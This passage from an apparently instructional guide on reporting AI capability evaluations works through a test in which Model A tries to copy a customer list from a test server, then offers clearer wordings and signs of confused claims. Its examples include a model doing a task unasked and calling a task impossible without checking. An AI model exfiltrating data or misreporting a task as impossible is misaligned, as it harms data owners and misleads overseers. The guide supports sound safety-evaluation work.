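| "It is impossible for the model to copy the list." | False, and unjustified from the start |
| "A larger budget would not help." | False |
| "Our credence is 0.3 that it would meet the 5% standard with 20 million tokens and the best public tools." | Still correct as a record of what the evaluators thought in October, but out of date |

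The sentences about 2 million tokens are still useful because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do with a model.

The two successes don't refute the credence of 0.3, because the model may still fall short of 5%. But the evaluators should revise it. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally plausible would now have a credence of about 0.4 that the rate with 20 million tokens is at least 5%. That figure is for the tools used in the test, and better tools might raise the rate further, so the evaluators settle on 0.5 to 0.6. Their final wording is:

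> We tested whether Model A (version of 1 September 2026) could copy the customer list from our test server, using a command line. In October, with up to 2 million tokens per attempt, it failed all 60 attempts (95% upper bound on the success rate, 4.9%). We conclude that it falls short of the 5% standard at that budget. Two successes in a further 60 attempts would overturn this conclusion. In November, with up to 20 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 2 of 60 attempts (3.3%, with a 95% lower bound of 0.6% and upper bound of 10%). Both successes took more than 6 million tokens. The model can sometimes copy the list at this budget, but we don't know whether it meets the 5% standard. We put the probability that it would meet the standard with the best public tools at 0.5 to 0.6. We are unsure mainly because we tried only one set of tools. We will test again by 1 March 2027, or earlier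 if a better set becomes available.

The figure of two successes comes from the same kind of bound. One success in 120 attempts would still put the upper bound below 5%, but two would put it slightly above.

If the true rate with the larger budget is about 3.3%, showing that it is below 5% would take several hundred attempts, and the manager may not want to wait for them. At a rate of 3.3%, a thief who makes 20 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting the list at least once.

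### Phrases to replace

The replacements below are examples with invented numbers. Where a phrase has several possible meanings, the writer has to choose one.

| Vague phrase | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X." | "The model failed all 60 attempts at X with these tools and up to 2 million tokens each." |
| "X is impossible for the model." | "The test machine has no network hardware, so the model cannot use it to connect to a network." |
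| "The model is unlikely to do X." | "It succeeds in about 3% of attempts." / "It did X unasked in 2 of 500 runs." / "Our credence that it can do X is 0.1." |
| "The model may not do X." | "The rules forbid the model to do X." / "The model might fail at X." |
| "The model can do X." | "The model did X in 2 of 60 attempts." |
| "We cannot rule out X." | "Our tests don't settle whether the model can do X. Our credence that it can is 0.2 to 0.4." |
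| "We found no evidence of X." | "Two testers spent 80 hours looking for X and did not find it." / "We did not test for X." |
| "The model is below the threshold." | "It scored 52%. Before the test, we decided to treat any score below 60% as strong evidence that it lacks the ability." |
| "AI cannot do X." | "Model A, which we tested in October 2026 without web search, failed at X." |
| "The task proved impossible." | "The model stopped after 140 of 2,000 turns and called the task impossible. We have not checked whether it is." |

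### Signs of a confused claim

A reviewer can often spot a confused claim without knowing much about the test. Common signs are:

- The evaluators give a percentage without saying whether it is a share of attempts, of prompts or of their own confidence.
- The model "did not" do something in the results but "cannot" do it in the summary.
- The tests covered one version of one model, and the conclusion is about "current AI systems".
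- The only reason for calling a task impossible is a number of failures.
- The report describes a model as more dangerous than the last one, although only the evaluators' knowledge has changed.
- The evaluators are 98% sure that the model lacks an ability, but mention elsewhere that they tried only one set of tools.

If the meaning is still unclear, the reviewer can ask the writer two questions. The first is whether the sentence could be false even if the evaluators reasoned well, in which case it makes a claim about the model. The second is whether it could stop being true without any change to the model or its surroundings, in which case it makes a claim about the evidence. If both answers are yes, the sentence probably makes two claims, and the writer should split it.
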